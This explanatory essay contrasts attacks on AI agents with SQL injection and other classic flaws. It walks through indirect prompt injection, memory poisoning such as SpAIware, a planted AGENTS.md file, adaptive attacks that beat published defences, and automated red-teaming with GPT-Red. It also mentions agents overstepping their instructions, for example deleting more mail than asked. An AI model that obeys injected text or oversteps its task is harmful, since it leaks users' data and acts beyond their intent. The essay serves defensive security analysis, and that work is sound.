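# How attacks on AI agents differ from attacks on traditional applications

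## What an application attack is and what an agent adds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and calling tools. A language model is software that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, for example by searching a database, running a command or sending an email. Developers have built agents that write software, browse the web and handle customer requests. In a traditional application, such as a web shop with a database, programmers fix the possible actions in code before anyone uses it. An agent's next action depends on the text the model has received so far, so an attacker who can supply some of that text may be able to steer the agent.

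Sources differ on how much agents change security. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 128 papers in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* and call the security challenges of agents fundamentally different from those of traditional software. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies instead emphasise what stays the same. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, so organisations should protect agents within the security frameworks they already have. The US government asked for public comments on agent security in early 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that the old principles still apply but need adapting. Identifying which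 parts are new requires comparing attacks on agents with an older attack.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a defect or weakness that an attacker can use to cause harm, and an exploit is an attack that uses one. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's textbook chapter *Basic Concepts and Terminology* (2025) illustrates the terms with a bank robbery. The robber enters by the front door, walks to the vault and guesses that the combination is 1-2-3. The weak combination is the vulnerability, and the sequence from door to open vault is the attack path. The robber could also have started at the staff entrance or dug a tunnel. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or get something out.

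Privilege is the right to access data or resources, and the rule of least privilege is to grant only what a task needs. *Introduction to Software Security* (Kohnfelder, Heymann and Miller, 2022) pairs the attack surface with the impact surface, the set of all final actions that an attacker can bring about. The two can differ greatly in size, since a single small entry point may give an attacker access to the whole system.

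A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties trusted to different degrees. A bank counter is one, because the customer may ask for anything and the clerk decides what to hand over.

### SQL injection in a customer-search form

Suppose a company has a web page where sales staff look up customers by name. A single database table holds all the customers, but each employee may see only their own. When an employee types a name, the application pastes it into a partly written command in SQL, a language for querying databases. The command returns the rows where the owner is that employee and the name is whatever the employee typed. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for SQL injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, works through an attack on this kind of search.

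The attacker is a dishonest employee, or somebody with an employee's password. Instead of a name, the attacker types a fragment containing a quotation mark and an extra condition. SQL uses quotation marks to show where a piece of data begins and ends. The attacker's mark therefore closes the name early, and the database server parses what follows as part of the command. The extra condition holds for every row in the table, so the test that the server applies to each row now has this shape:

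(owner is this employee AND name matches) OR (something always true)

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition is true for every row, regardless of owner. The server returns the complete customer table, and the web page displays it.

The vulnerability is that the application pastes the contents of the name box into a command. The name box is part of the attack surface, and a trust boundary runs between it and the code that builds the command. The employee had no right to read the whole table, but the application's database account had that privilege because it has to serve all employees. The attacker did not break into that account, because the application used it on the attacker's behalf. With other fragments, an attacker can alter or delete records, log in as another user and, on some database servers, run operating-system commands, as MITRE notes.

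According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *SQL Injection Attacks* (2025), the attack is possible when a program builds the command while it is running, includes user input in the command, and fails to check that input properly. The standard defense is a prepared statement. The programmer writes the command once, with a placeholder for the name, and the application sends the typed text separately. The server never parses that text as SQL, so if an attacker submits the same fragment, the server only looks for a customer with that name. MITRE also recommends giving the application a database account with minimal rights, which doesn't prevent an injection but limits the damage if one succeeds.

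SQL injection still occurs, although prepared statements, which prevent it, have existed for more than twenty years. IEEE's *SQL Injection* cites more than 14,000 recorded vulnerabilities. That total built up over decades, so it is consistent with the judgement of David C, a specialist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that websites now rarely have the problem. Engineers know what causes SQL injection and how to remove the cause, so it persists where someone has failed to apply the remedy.

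### The agent loop

An agent also takes in text and sends commands to other systems, but a language model sits between the input and the commands. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. The scaffolding is needed because a model by itself only produces text, and ordinary code has to carry out whatever that text requests.

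The AI developer Anthropic documents the resulting loop for its agent-building kit, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes nearly the same one for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex:

1. The scaffolding assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets at one step: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history so far.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool.
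3. If there is a request, the scaffolding runs the tool.
4. The scaffolding adds the tool's result to the context and queries the model again.

The cycle stops when the model's output contains no tool request. In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the agent to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, opens two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. Nobody specified this sequence in advance. A harder task can take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says there could be hundreds before control returns to the user.

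A web page or file that the agent opens early in its loop is normally still in the context many steps later, unless the scaffolding has condensed the history to save space. Codex labels each item in its context with a role, such as "developer" or "user", to indicate how much weight the content should carry. But David C points out that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, because of how they process text. The labels therefore influence the model's output but don't guarantee that the model will respect them.

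Permissions are firmer because the scaffolding checks them in ordinary code. A developer can approve a tool in advance, block it, or require a person's consent for each use. But blocking a call does not end the task. In Anthropic's system, the refusal goes back into the context as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

Most agents have more around them than this bare loop:

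- Memory consists of stored notes that the agent can retrieve in later sessions.
- A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that a user installs to give the agent a new ability. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a skill file that records a user's manual checks, so that the agent can run them on its own work.
- The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, including tools that other companies operate. Codex confines its own command-running tool to a sandbox, an enforced enclosure that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Tools that arrive through MCP fall outside it and have to supply their own protection, as Bolin explains.
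- Delegation means that one agent hands part of a task to another. In Anthropic's kit the main agent gets back only the helper's final response, without the steps that led to it.

Kim and colleagues treat the difference between a simple chatbot and a full agent as a matter of degree. They use seven scales, including how much outside data a system takes in, who determines the order of its steps, and whether it can change things or only read them. More flexibility on these scales generally means a wider attack surface.

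### A mail assistant on the same database

Suppose the company from the search-form example introduces an assistant for its sales staff. The assistant is an agent with tools for reading incoming mail, looking up customer records and sending mail. The lookup tool queries the same customer table as the search form. The company now uses prepared statements everywhere, so nobody can access the table by SQL injection.

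An outsider can still try prompt injection, in which the model follows an attacker's text as if it were an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a message. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on agents into six stages, and the mail assistant can illustrate each one.

The attack begins with insertion. The outsider emails the sales address an ordinary enquiry that includes instructions telling the assistant to collect customer records and mail them to an external address. This requires no password and no knowledge of the company's code. The instructions have no effect until exposure, which may come hours later, when an employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. The mail tool returns the message, and the scaffolding adds it to the context next to the employee's request.

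The attack succeeds or fails at the interpretation stage. Developers train models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, and the model may well just summarise the enquiry. If it instead treats the passage as part of its task, activation follows. The model requests a customer lookup, the scaffolding runs it and adds the records to the context, and the model then requests an outgoing message that contains them. The wording of the employee's request affects how likely this is. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that a broad order to review one's mail and do whatever it requires makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model.

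In the persistence and spread stage, an assistant with memory might also save a note that repeats the instruction in later sessions. The last stage, detection and recovery, happens only if someone notices the attack.

After activation, the company has a hijacked agent, one that carries out an attacker's instructions with its own legitimate access. Every component apart from the model behaved as its programmers intended. The database received a well-formed query from an authorized account, and the mail server sent a message from a valid sender. Security engineers use an older term, the confused deputy, for a privileged component that makes a request on behalf of somebody who lacks the privilege. The search form was a confused deputy too, but its attacker controlled the meaning of one command, while the mail assistant's attacker controlled the choice of commands across every tool the assistant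 has. David C therefore tells designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, and doubts that anyone will ever cure prompt injection as completely as prepared statements cure SQL injection.

The scenario closely resembles a real attack called EchoLeak, which Kim and colleagues describe. Malicious content in a business email caused an agent to send sensitive data to a server the attacker controlled, without the victim having to click on anything. Such cases show that this kind of attack works, but not that criminals use it often. In its March reply to NIST's notice, Anthropic (2026) judged that phishing and ransomware still paid most attackers better than targeting agents did, and expected this to change as companies gave agents more access.

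### Attacks on agents, attacks with agents, and agents that overreach

News about "AI agents and security" mixes three kinds of event. In an attack on an agent, someone turns another party's agent against that party, as in the mail example. In an attack carried out with an agent, the attacker runs the agent against some other system, which may contain no AI. In the third kind, an agent exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved. NIST asked for comments on attacks on agents and on uncompromised models that still cause harm, but expressly excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

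In one of Anthropic's examples of overreach, a user asks an agent to delete all mail from the last month and all mail from a certain person, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either. In another, an agent without access to mail passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In both cases, nobody breaks in or intends harm, and the agent stays within its permissions.

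The same visible result can have three different causes. If the customer table ends up in a stranger's inbox, the assistant may have followed an injected instruction, an intruder's own agent may have broken into the database, or the assistant may have interpreted "update our partners" too broadly. Investigators have to establish whether there was an attacker and whose agent sent the data.

Some cases are close to the boundary between an attack on an agent and an attack carried out with one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad rights to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The request contains no hidden text, and the insider is a user of the agent, but this is still an attack on the agent because the insider gets it to delete logs that their own account could not delete.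 If the same person had used a private agent to write a program for wiping logs, that would have been an attack carried out with an agent.

### Five dimensions of comparison

A fair comparison between attacks on agents and attacks on traditional applications keeps the company, data and access rights the same, uses the most similar older attack, and tests each dimension separately. Attacks on agents can easily look unprecedented when compared with a weak older example. SQL injection already turned data into instructions and used the application's privileges. It could also operate on a large scale. MITRE records that in 2008 a single attack string compromised a large number of web servers running many different programs.

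- Where an attacker gets in: the difference is real if content that a traditional application would merely store or display can take control of an agent that reads it.
- How much damage follows: the difference is real if a hijacked agent can do harm that an attacker could not have done by taking over a conventional program with the same credentials.
- How fast it happens: the difference is real if the model's choice of each next step shortens the time from entry to harm, compared with an attack that a script already automates.
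- What record it leaves: the difference is real if logs complete enough to reconstruct an attack on an application cannot show whether an agent's action came from its user or from an attacker.
- How it spreads: the difference is real if malicious text can pass from one agent to the next in their ordinary output, with no need for a flaw in the code of each new victim or for a person to open anything.

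## Why text can take control of an agent

The doubt that David C expressed in December 2025, that prompt injection will ever have a cure as complete as prepared statements, rests on an argument with four steps:

1. SQL injection and several other serious attacks occur when a system executes something that its programmers meant as data.
2. In a database engine, instructions and data are different kinds of thing. Instructions are what the engine does, and data is what it stores or compares. Engineers can therefore enforce the separation, which removes the flaw at its root.
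3. A language model contains no such difference. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one.
4. Every defence against prompt injection therefore imposes a distinction on a technology that lacks it. Such defences can make successful attacks rarer, but some risk will remain.

If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C adds, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

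The claim that some risk will always remain is a prediction. A model could learn during training to ignore commands in an email, even though nothing in its design forces it to, and only experiments can show how reliably it would do so.

### Placeholders and markers

For the customer-search form, the fixed command in a prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, looks like this, with question marks as the placeholders:

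SELECT * FROM customers WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?

The engine parses this and makes a plan to go through the table, compare the owner column with one value and the name column with another, and return the rows that pass both tests. It uses the two actual values only after that, so a quotation mark or an OR in the name can't change the command. This holds for every possible string, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name or any other part of the command's structure, so a programmer who builds those parts from user input can still introduce the flaw.

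Markers are the closest thing a prompt has to placeholders. The scaffolding puts tags around an incoming email and adds a standing instruction to treat everything between them as data. David C accepts that this makes injection harder. But the model receives the tags, the standing instruction, the employee's request and the attacker's email as one sequence, and runs the same calculation over all of it to produce the next token. A developer can reserve the tags and strip them from incoming mail so that an attacker cannot fake the end of the data, but this does not limit how the text between the tags affects the output.

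An email assistant would be useless if the emails it read couldn't affect its output. A customer's name affects the result of a database search only through one comparison, whereas an email can change which tool the assistant calls, what it looks up and what it writes. Sometimes the user even wants the agent to carry out instructions that it finds, such as the installation steps in a software manual. Knowing where a sentence came from therefore isn't enough to decide whether the agent should act on it.

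### The confused deputy

David C suggests that engineers stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection and treat the model as a confused deputy. The term comes from Norman Hardy's 1988 article about a compiler on a commercial timesharing service, where many customers shared a machine. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, SYSX, because it kept usage statistics there. The service kept its billing records in the same directory.

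One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered the directory containing that file, and opened it. The compiler then overwrote the billing data.

The compiler used the filename only as data, so the customer injected no code. The problem was that the filename came with no permission attached, so the compiler used its own. A "capability" fixes this by combining the name with the permission. Instead of a name, the customer hands the compiler a file that the customer has already opened, so someone who cannot open the billing file cannot hand it over.

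So even a perfect separation of data from instructions would not prevent every attack of this type. David C's phrase "inherently confusable" is also a claim about repair. Hardy's compiler could go wrong about one thing, whose authority applied to a filename, and a programmer could fix that by rewriting a known point in the code. An agent has no such faulty line to correct, because any text in its context can mislead it about what its task is and whom the task is for, at any step of its loop.

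Part of Hardy's remedy still applies because it works by removing authority and doesn't require a cleverer deputy. David C repeats a similar rule from an online exchange between developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do build on the same idea.

### Older attacks with the same flaw

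David C names two older attacks that also turn data into instructions. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into a fixed block of memory without checking the length. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include the address of the processor's next instruction. The attacker can replace that address with one that points to their own input. In cross-site scripting, an attacker posts text containing a script to a website, and later visitors' browsers run the script as though the site's owner had written it.

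Software mixed data and instructions decades before language models existed, and the resulting flaws have persisted. Programmers still introduce buffer overflows and cross-site scripting flaws. But a programmer who checks the length of the input is certain to prevent the overflow, and one who encodes posted text correctly makes the browser display it instead of running it.

Some respected defences against traditional attacks are only probabilistic. David C's example of a separation enforced in hardware is the Memory Tagging Extension in ARM processors, which labels small blocks of memory and stops a program that tries to reach one with the wrong label. It has only sixteen labels, so a stray access will sometimes match by chance. Engineers accept this, but an exact fix is usually available for each flaw they find.

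Human employees are a better precedent for a weakness without a cure. Fraudsters have long talked employees into misusing their access, and companies respond by limiting what any one employee can approve. Some of the same methods work on agents. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks from a large public contest into 27 strategies. Two of the three most successful were ordinary social engineering: telling the target to stop questioning the request, and offering rewards or threatening punishment.

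For more than a decade, researchers have made image classifiers mislabel pictures by changing the input slightly, and have broken one published defence after another. Agents are new in combining this kind of unreliability with access to tools, so an attacker who misleads one can cause more than a wrong label, such as having it send customer data to an outsider.

### Published defences against adaptive attackers

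*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether twelve published defences still work when an attacker tailors the attack to them. Some were defences against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically from tests that used a fixed collection of known attacks or a weak automated search.

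Nasr and colleagues instead generated a batch of attack texts, scored them against the defended model, used the promising ones to generate the next batch, and repeated the process. In one version, a language model suggested changes to the best texts so far. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. They also held an online contest with over 500 human participants.

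Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Like placeholders, spotlighting is meant to keep trusted text separate from other text, which it does with special delimiters. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. On a standard set of agent tasks, known attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as a routine check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not stop this attack, because the agent is still trying to fulfil that request.

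Training on examples of attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under the adaptive search. Of four separate detectors that screen text for injections, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the most resistant, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless mail.

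The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the automated search received the detectors' confidence scores as feedback, so these rates don't estimate what a typical criminal would achieve. They wanted to know whether each defence could be relied on at all, which is the relevant test for step 4 of David C's argument, and none of the twelve passed. But the result covers only those twelve defences, and Nasr and colleagues point to a more promising method, which is to train a model against attacks that keep adapting to it. In research on image classifiers, only this kind of training produced real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it included.

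### Training against an attacker that learns

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training of that kind for language models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacking model it keeps for internal use, alongside a group of defending models. The training took place in simulated settings where the attacker controlled, for example, the body of an email or part of a file. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they couldn't score well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

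OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with people, using a copy of the contest Dziemian and colleagues had studied. In the original contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, the agent had a harmless task, and the attacker could write one part of something the agent would read. To win, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, and Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

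Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers found one in 13%. These are percentages of scenarios, not attempts, so they can't be compared with the 0.5% and 8.5%, and they don't show how many attempts each side needed. Even so, the human testers' low success rate was poor evidence that GPT-5.1 was safe.

GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

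OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself rather than in material the agent fetches, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections. The success rate of one family of attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning, fell from more than 95% against GPT-5.1 to below 10%. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

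This is strong evidence that a model can learn much of the distinction its design lacks, but weaker evidence about attackers who differ from GPT-Red. The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the same opponent whose attacks were used in training, although OpenAI tested it in settings it had held back. OpenAI also says it kept finding new attacks that broke existing models as it scaled up this training.

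### Results for newer models

For the mail assistant, robustness to indirect injection matters most, and it has improved less than robustness to direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol, which was 99.99% robust against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, or about one failure in 10,000 and one in 35, respectively. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model released in September, describes it as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rate.

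When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it reported that the model was its most robust so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injections. An attack's chance of success also depends heavily on the protections around the model. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, an attacker that rewrote its attacks in response to failures hijacked a browser agent running an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them.

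OpenAI says that its successive models have become more robust over time, but a new release can still do worse on some tests. VentureBeat notes that on one of the company's own tests, which used known attacks arriving through connected services, the score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. By contrast, a programmer who has put a prepared statement in the right place doesn't have to test that defense again after every database upgrade.

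### What a low success rate means when attackers can retry

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. Against a correct prepared statement, the chance stays at zero however often the attacker tries.

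Real attempts are not independent, and measurements show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks. The middle column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
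| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the success of repeated attempts because some targets are harder than others. If half of an attacker's possible targets resist every attempt and the other half fail 2% of the time, the average success rate is still 1%, but a hundred attempts per target succeed against only 43% of targets because repetition doesn't help against the resistant half. Results for Claude Opus 4.6, also from VentureBeat, vary widely between environments. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In a graphical interface, with the model reasoning at length and no extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

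Attackers can also do better than the formula suggests, because they learn. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes in the contest grew roughly in proportion to attempts, without leveling off. For several models, successes began to come faster partway through, possibly because participants were reusing a method that worked. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model.

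This weakens David C's advice that defenders watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack, which he gives because he expects attackers to need several tries to refine one. Watching for failed calls will catch an attacker who practises on the target, but GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine first. Anyone who can rent the same model or a similar one could do the same, so the victim may see only the attempt that works.

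An attacker can also target many agents with one web page instead of repeatedly attacking the same victim. If a thousand agents read a page containing an injection that works 1% of the time, the injection will hijack about ten of them.

Agents can reasonably be held to a standard of zero successful injections, even though encryption also rests on probability. The chance of guessing a long random key is so small that no feasible number of attempts makes a difference, and mathematicians can calculate it without knowing who the attacker is. An injection rate only measures how often particular attacks succeed. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded in the public contest and 4.7% in Gray Swan's benchmark. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defence's security doesn't rest on computational difficulty the way encryption's does if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can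 overcome it in a day.

Even a long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that an agent is secure. Willison (2026) discusses a mail assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000, at the 95% confidence level. A better attacker might succeed more often. Willison thinks that the training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

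## The attack surface of an agent

An outsider can reach the mail assistant with an email, whereas only somebody with an employee's login can type into the search form. To compare the two systems properly, one needs a way to list everything an attacker could use and to weigh each item. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, developed one for comparing similar products, such as two mail servers. They define the attack surface as three sets:

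⟨M, C, I⟩

- M contains the entry and exit points. An entry point is a piece of the program's code that receives data from outside, whether from a user, from storage or as another system's reply. An exit point is a piece of code that sends data out.
- C contains the channels, which are the connections an attacker can use to reach the system, such as a network socket.
- I contains the untrusted data items. These are files, database records and other stored data that the program reads or writes and that an attacker can also reach.

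Merely counting the items would be misleading, because some are much more useful to an attacker than others. Manadhata and colleagues therefore give each item a weight:

weight = damage potential / effort

Damage potential is the harm an attacker can do by using the item, and effort is the work of getting the access rights to use it. Damage potential is estimated from the privileges a piece of code runs with, a channel's protocol, and a data item's type. A file scores higher than an entry in the Windows registry because a file can contain executable code. The final measurement is three sums, one each for code, channels, and data items. A high score means that attackers could exploit whatever bugs the software has with less effort and do more harm, not that the software has many bugs.

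### Counting the entries of two systems

The table shows the three sets for the search form and the simplest version of the mail assistant, leaving out logins, logs and configuration files.

| | Search form | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Receive the typed name; receive database rows | Receive the employee's request; receive mail; receive database rows |
| Exit points | Send the database query; send the results page | Query the mailbox; send the database query; send mail; answer the employee |
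| Channels | Browser; database | Chat window; mail server; database |
| Untrusted data | Customer table | Customer table; mailbox |
| Total | 7 | 12 |

By this count the assistant is a somewhat larger application, but the weights differ much more. An attacker needs an employee's password to use the search box but only the sales email address to put text in the mailbox, so the effort falls almost to zero. The damage potential also rises, because an email can affect how the assistant uses all its tools.

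The customer table appears in both columns. Suppose a customer can edit the delivery notes in their own record and writes instructions to an AI there. The search form displays the notes, which is harmless as long as the page encodes them correctly, but the assistant's lookup tool copies them into the model's context. Rating a data item by its type works for most programs, where plain text is safer than executable code, but not for an agent.

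### Who can write to each entry point

Kim and colleagues divide attackers into outsiders, users and insiders. Outsiders can only alter things the agent may read later, users can write to the agent directly, and insiders can change its components. Outsiders can reach most of an agent's entry points in some way.

The widest part of an agent's attack surface is the content it reads to do its work, such as web pages, emails and documents. In *SoK*, Dehghantanha (2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to find a popular software project and set it up. An attacker has added an instruction to the project's introductory file for any AI to download and run a certain program. A company's private document collection is harder to reach, because the attacker needs some way to add to it, but a few planted documents can be enough to steer an agent's answers. Kim and colleagues point out that harmful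 content doesn't have to contain instructions. If an agent pays invoices and an attacker supplies a false account number, the agent can send money to the wrong account while doing exactly what its user asked.

Tools add two kinds of text to the model's context, descriptions and results. A tool's provider writes a description of what the tool does and what inputs it needs, and the scaffolding puts it in the context so that the model can choose between tools. The description therefore affects what the agent does, whereas a software library's documentation has no effect on a traditional program while it runs. When the provider is another company connected through MCP, it can also change the tool after the customer has reviewed it. The tool's results may come from anyone who supplied data to the service behind it. Dehghantanha adds that an attacker could break into that service and send instructions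 through a connection the agent normally relies on.

Only the user and the agent write to stored memory, but an outsider whose text influences the agent may be able to get a note saved. ChatGPT can save information without an explicit request and takes its memories into account before each response, according to the security company Tenable. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, examines three routes into ChatGPT's memory: connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. These routes can let an outsider poison the memory, although Kim and colleagues list memory poisoning among the attacks that require inside access, which they consider less practical.

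Skills and project files are instructions by design. Users often install skills from public collections. For software projects, the most common instruction file is AGENTS.md, a plain text file that tells coding agents how to work on the project. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) reports that the file began with OpenAI's Codex and that Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's coding agent later adopted it. Anyone who can change the project can change this file. NVIDIA's security testers showed that a malicious dependency, an outside package that the project uses, could also inject instructions for Codex through AGENTS.md. NVIDIA concedes that such an attacker can already run code, so the attack is a new use of existing access.

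Finally, an agent may receive messages from other agents, and the content of those messages can come from anyone who has influenced the sender. If the agents share a message system that doesn't verify senders, an attacker with access to it can also pose as one of the agents.

### A planted AGENTS.md file

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an attack that used an AGENTS.md file and required no access to a software project. The company's monitoring product had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a package known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the computer's Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

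Forever Security then built a complete attack to show one possible explanation. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and the page's owner chooses the file's name and contents. Operating systems won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but this check doesn't cover text files. A coding agent that later starts in the folder reads the file as its working instructions. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) reports that Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of the company's tests and Claude Code in about half.

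Forever Security found that about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, though its customers may not be typical. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that the report is also advertising, since Forever Security sells monitoring for agents. There is good evidence that somebody tried this attack on a real machine and that it can be delivered through a web page, but we don't know whether the customer's file came from one.

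### Insertion and activation in the SpAIware attack

The planted file did nothing until somebody started an agent in the right folder. In many attacks on agents, insertion comes well before activation. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* demonstrated in 2024 how far apart the two can be. The attack worked on ChatGPT's app for Apple computers:

1. The attacker puts instructions on a website.
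2. A user asks ChatGPT to look at the site. The instructions make ChatGPT save a memory, which contains a further instruction.
3. The user ends the conversation, but the memory remains.
4. In each new conversation, the saved instruction makes ChatGPT include an invisible image in its replies. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains what the user has typed.
5. The app requests the image and thereby sends the user's text to the attacker.

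The attacker needs the website only once. The theft can then continue for weeks in conversations about unrelated subjects, even if the site is taken down. A test that starts each attack in a fresh conversation with an empty memory would miss everything after the second step.

OpenAI received a report about stealing data through images in April 2023, and that December it added a check on image addresses to the web version of ChatGPT. The Apple and Android apps came out the following year without effective protection. In May 2024, Embrace The Red reported that websites could plant memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. Embrace The Red demonstrated the full attack in June, and in September OpenAI fixed the Apple app so that it no longer sent conversations to the attacker through images. The fix closed the exit point but left the entry point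 open, so websites could still store memories.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from several universities and companies, criticizes both the entry point and the exit point. ChatGPT treats its memory as a trusted source of the user's preferences, so text from third parties should not have been able to change it. The app could also contact any server at any time, even when the user's request didn't require it, and nothing stopped private data from going to an untrusted one. Nelson reports in *ChatGPT's memory feature supercharges prompt injection* that the security company Radware later built another attack, ZombieAgent, which used ChatGPT's memory together with its connections to other services.

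### How many kinds of attack researchers have found

Truong-Le and colleagues systematically counted attacks on agents. They screened 186 sources published by July 2026 and kept 98, including academic papers, security advisories and incident reports.

The researchers count "atomic attacks". Two attacks are separate if they work by different mechanisms, or if they differ in an essential step such as how the attacker gets access or what triggers the attack. Changing the wording, the target model or the attacker's goal doesn't make a new attack. Malicious instructions in a web page and in an email can therefore count as one attack, but harmful instructions in one skill file and harmful code in another count as two. The researchers counted 284 attacks this way and assigned each to one of eight classes.

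| Class | Attacks | Sources covering it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and actions | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 |
| Skills and supply chain | 51 | 17 |
| Memory and document-retrieval poisoning | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors that wait for a trigger | 19 | 14 |
| Communication between agents | 18 | 12 |
| Manipulation of goals and plans | 11 | 4 |

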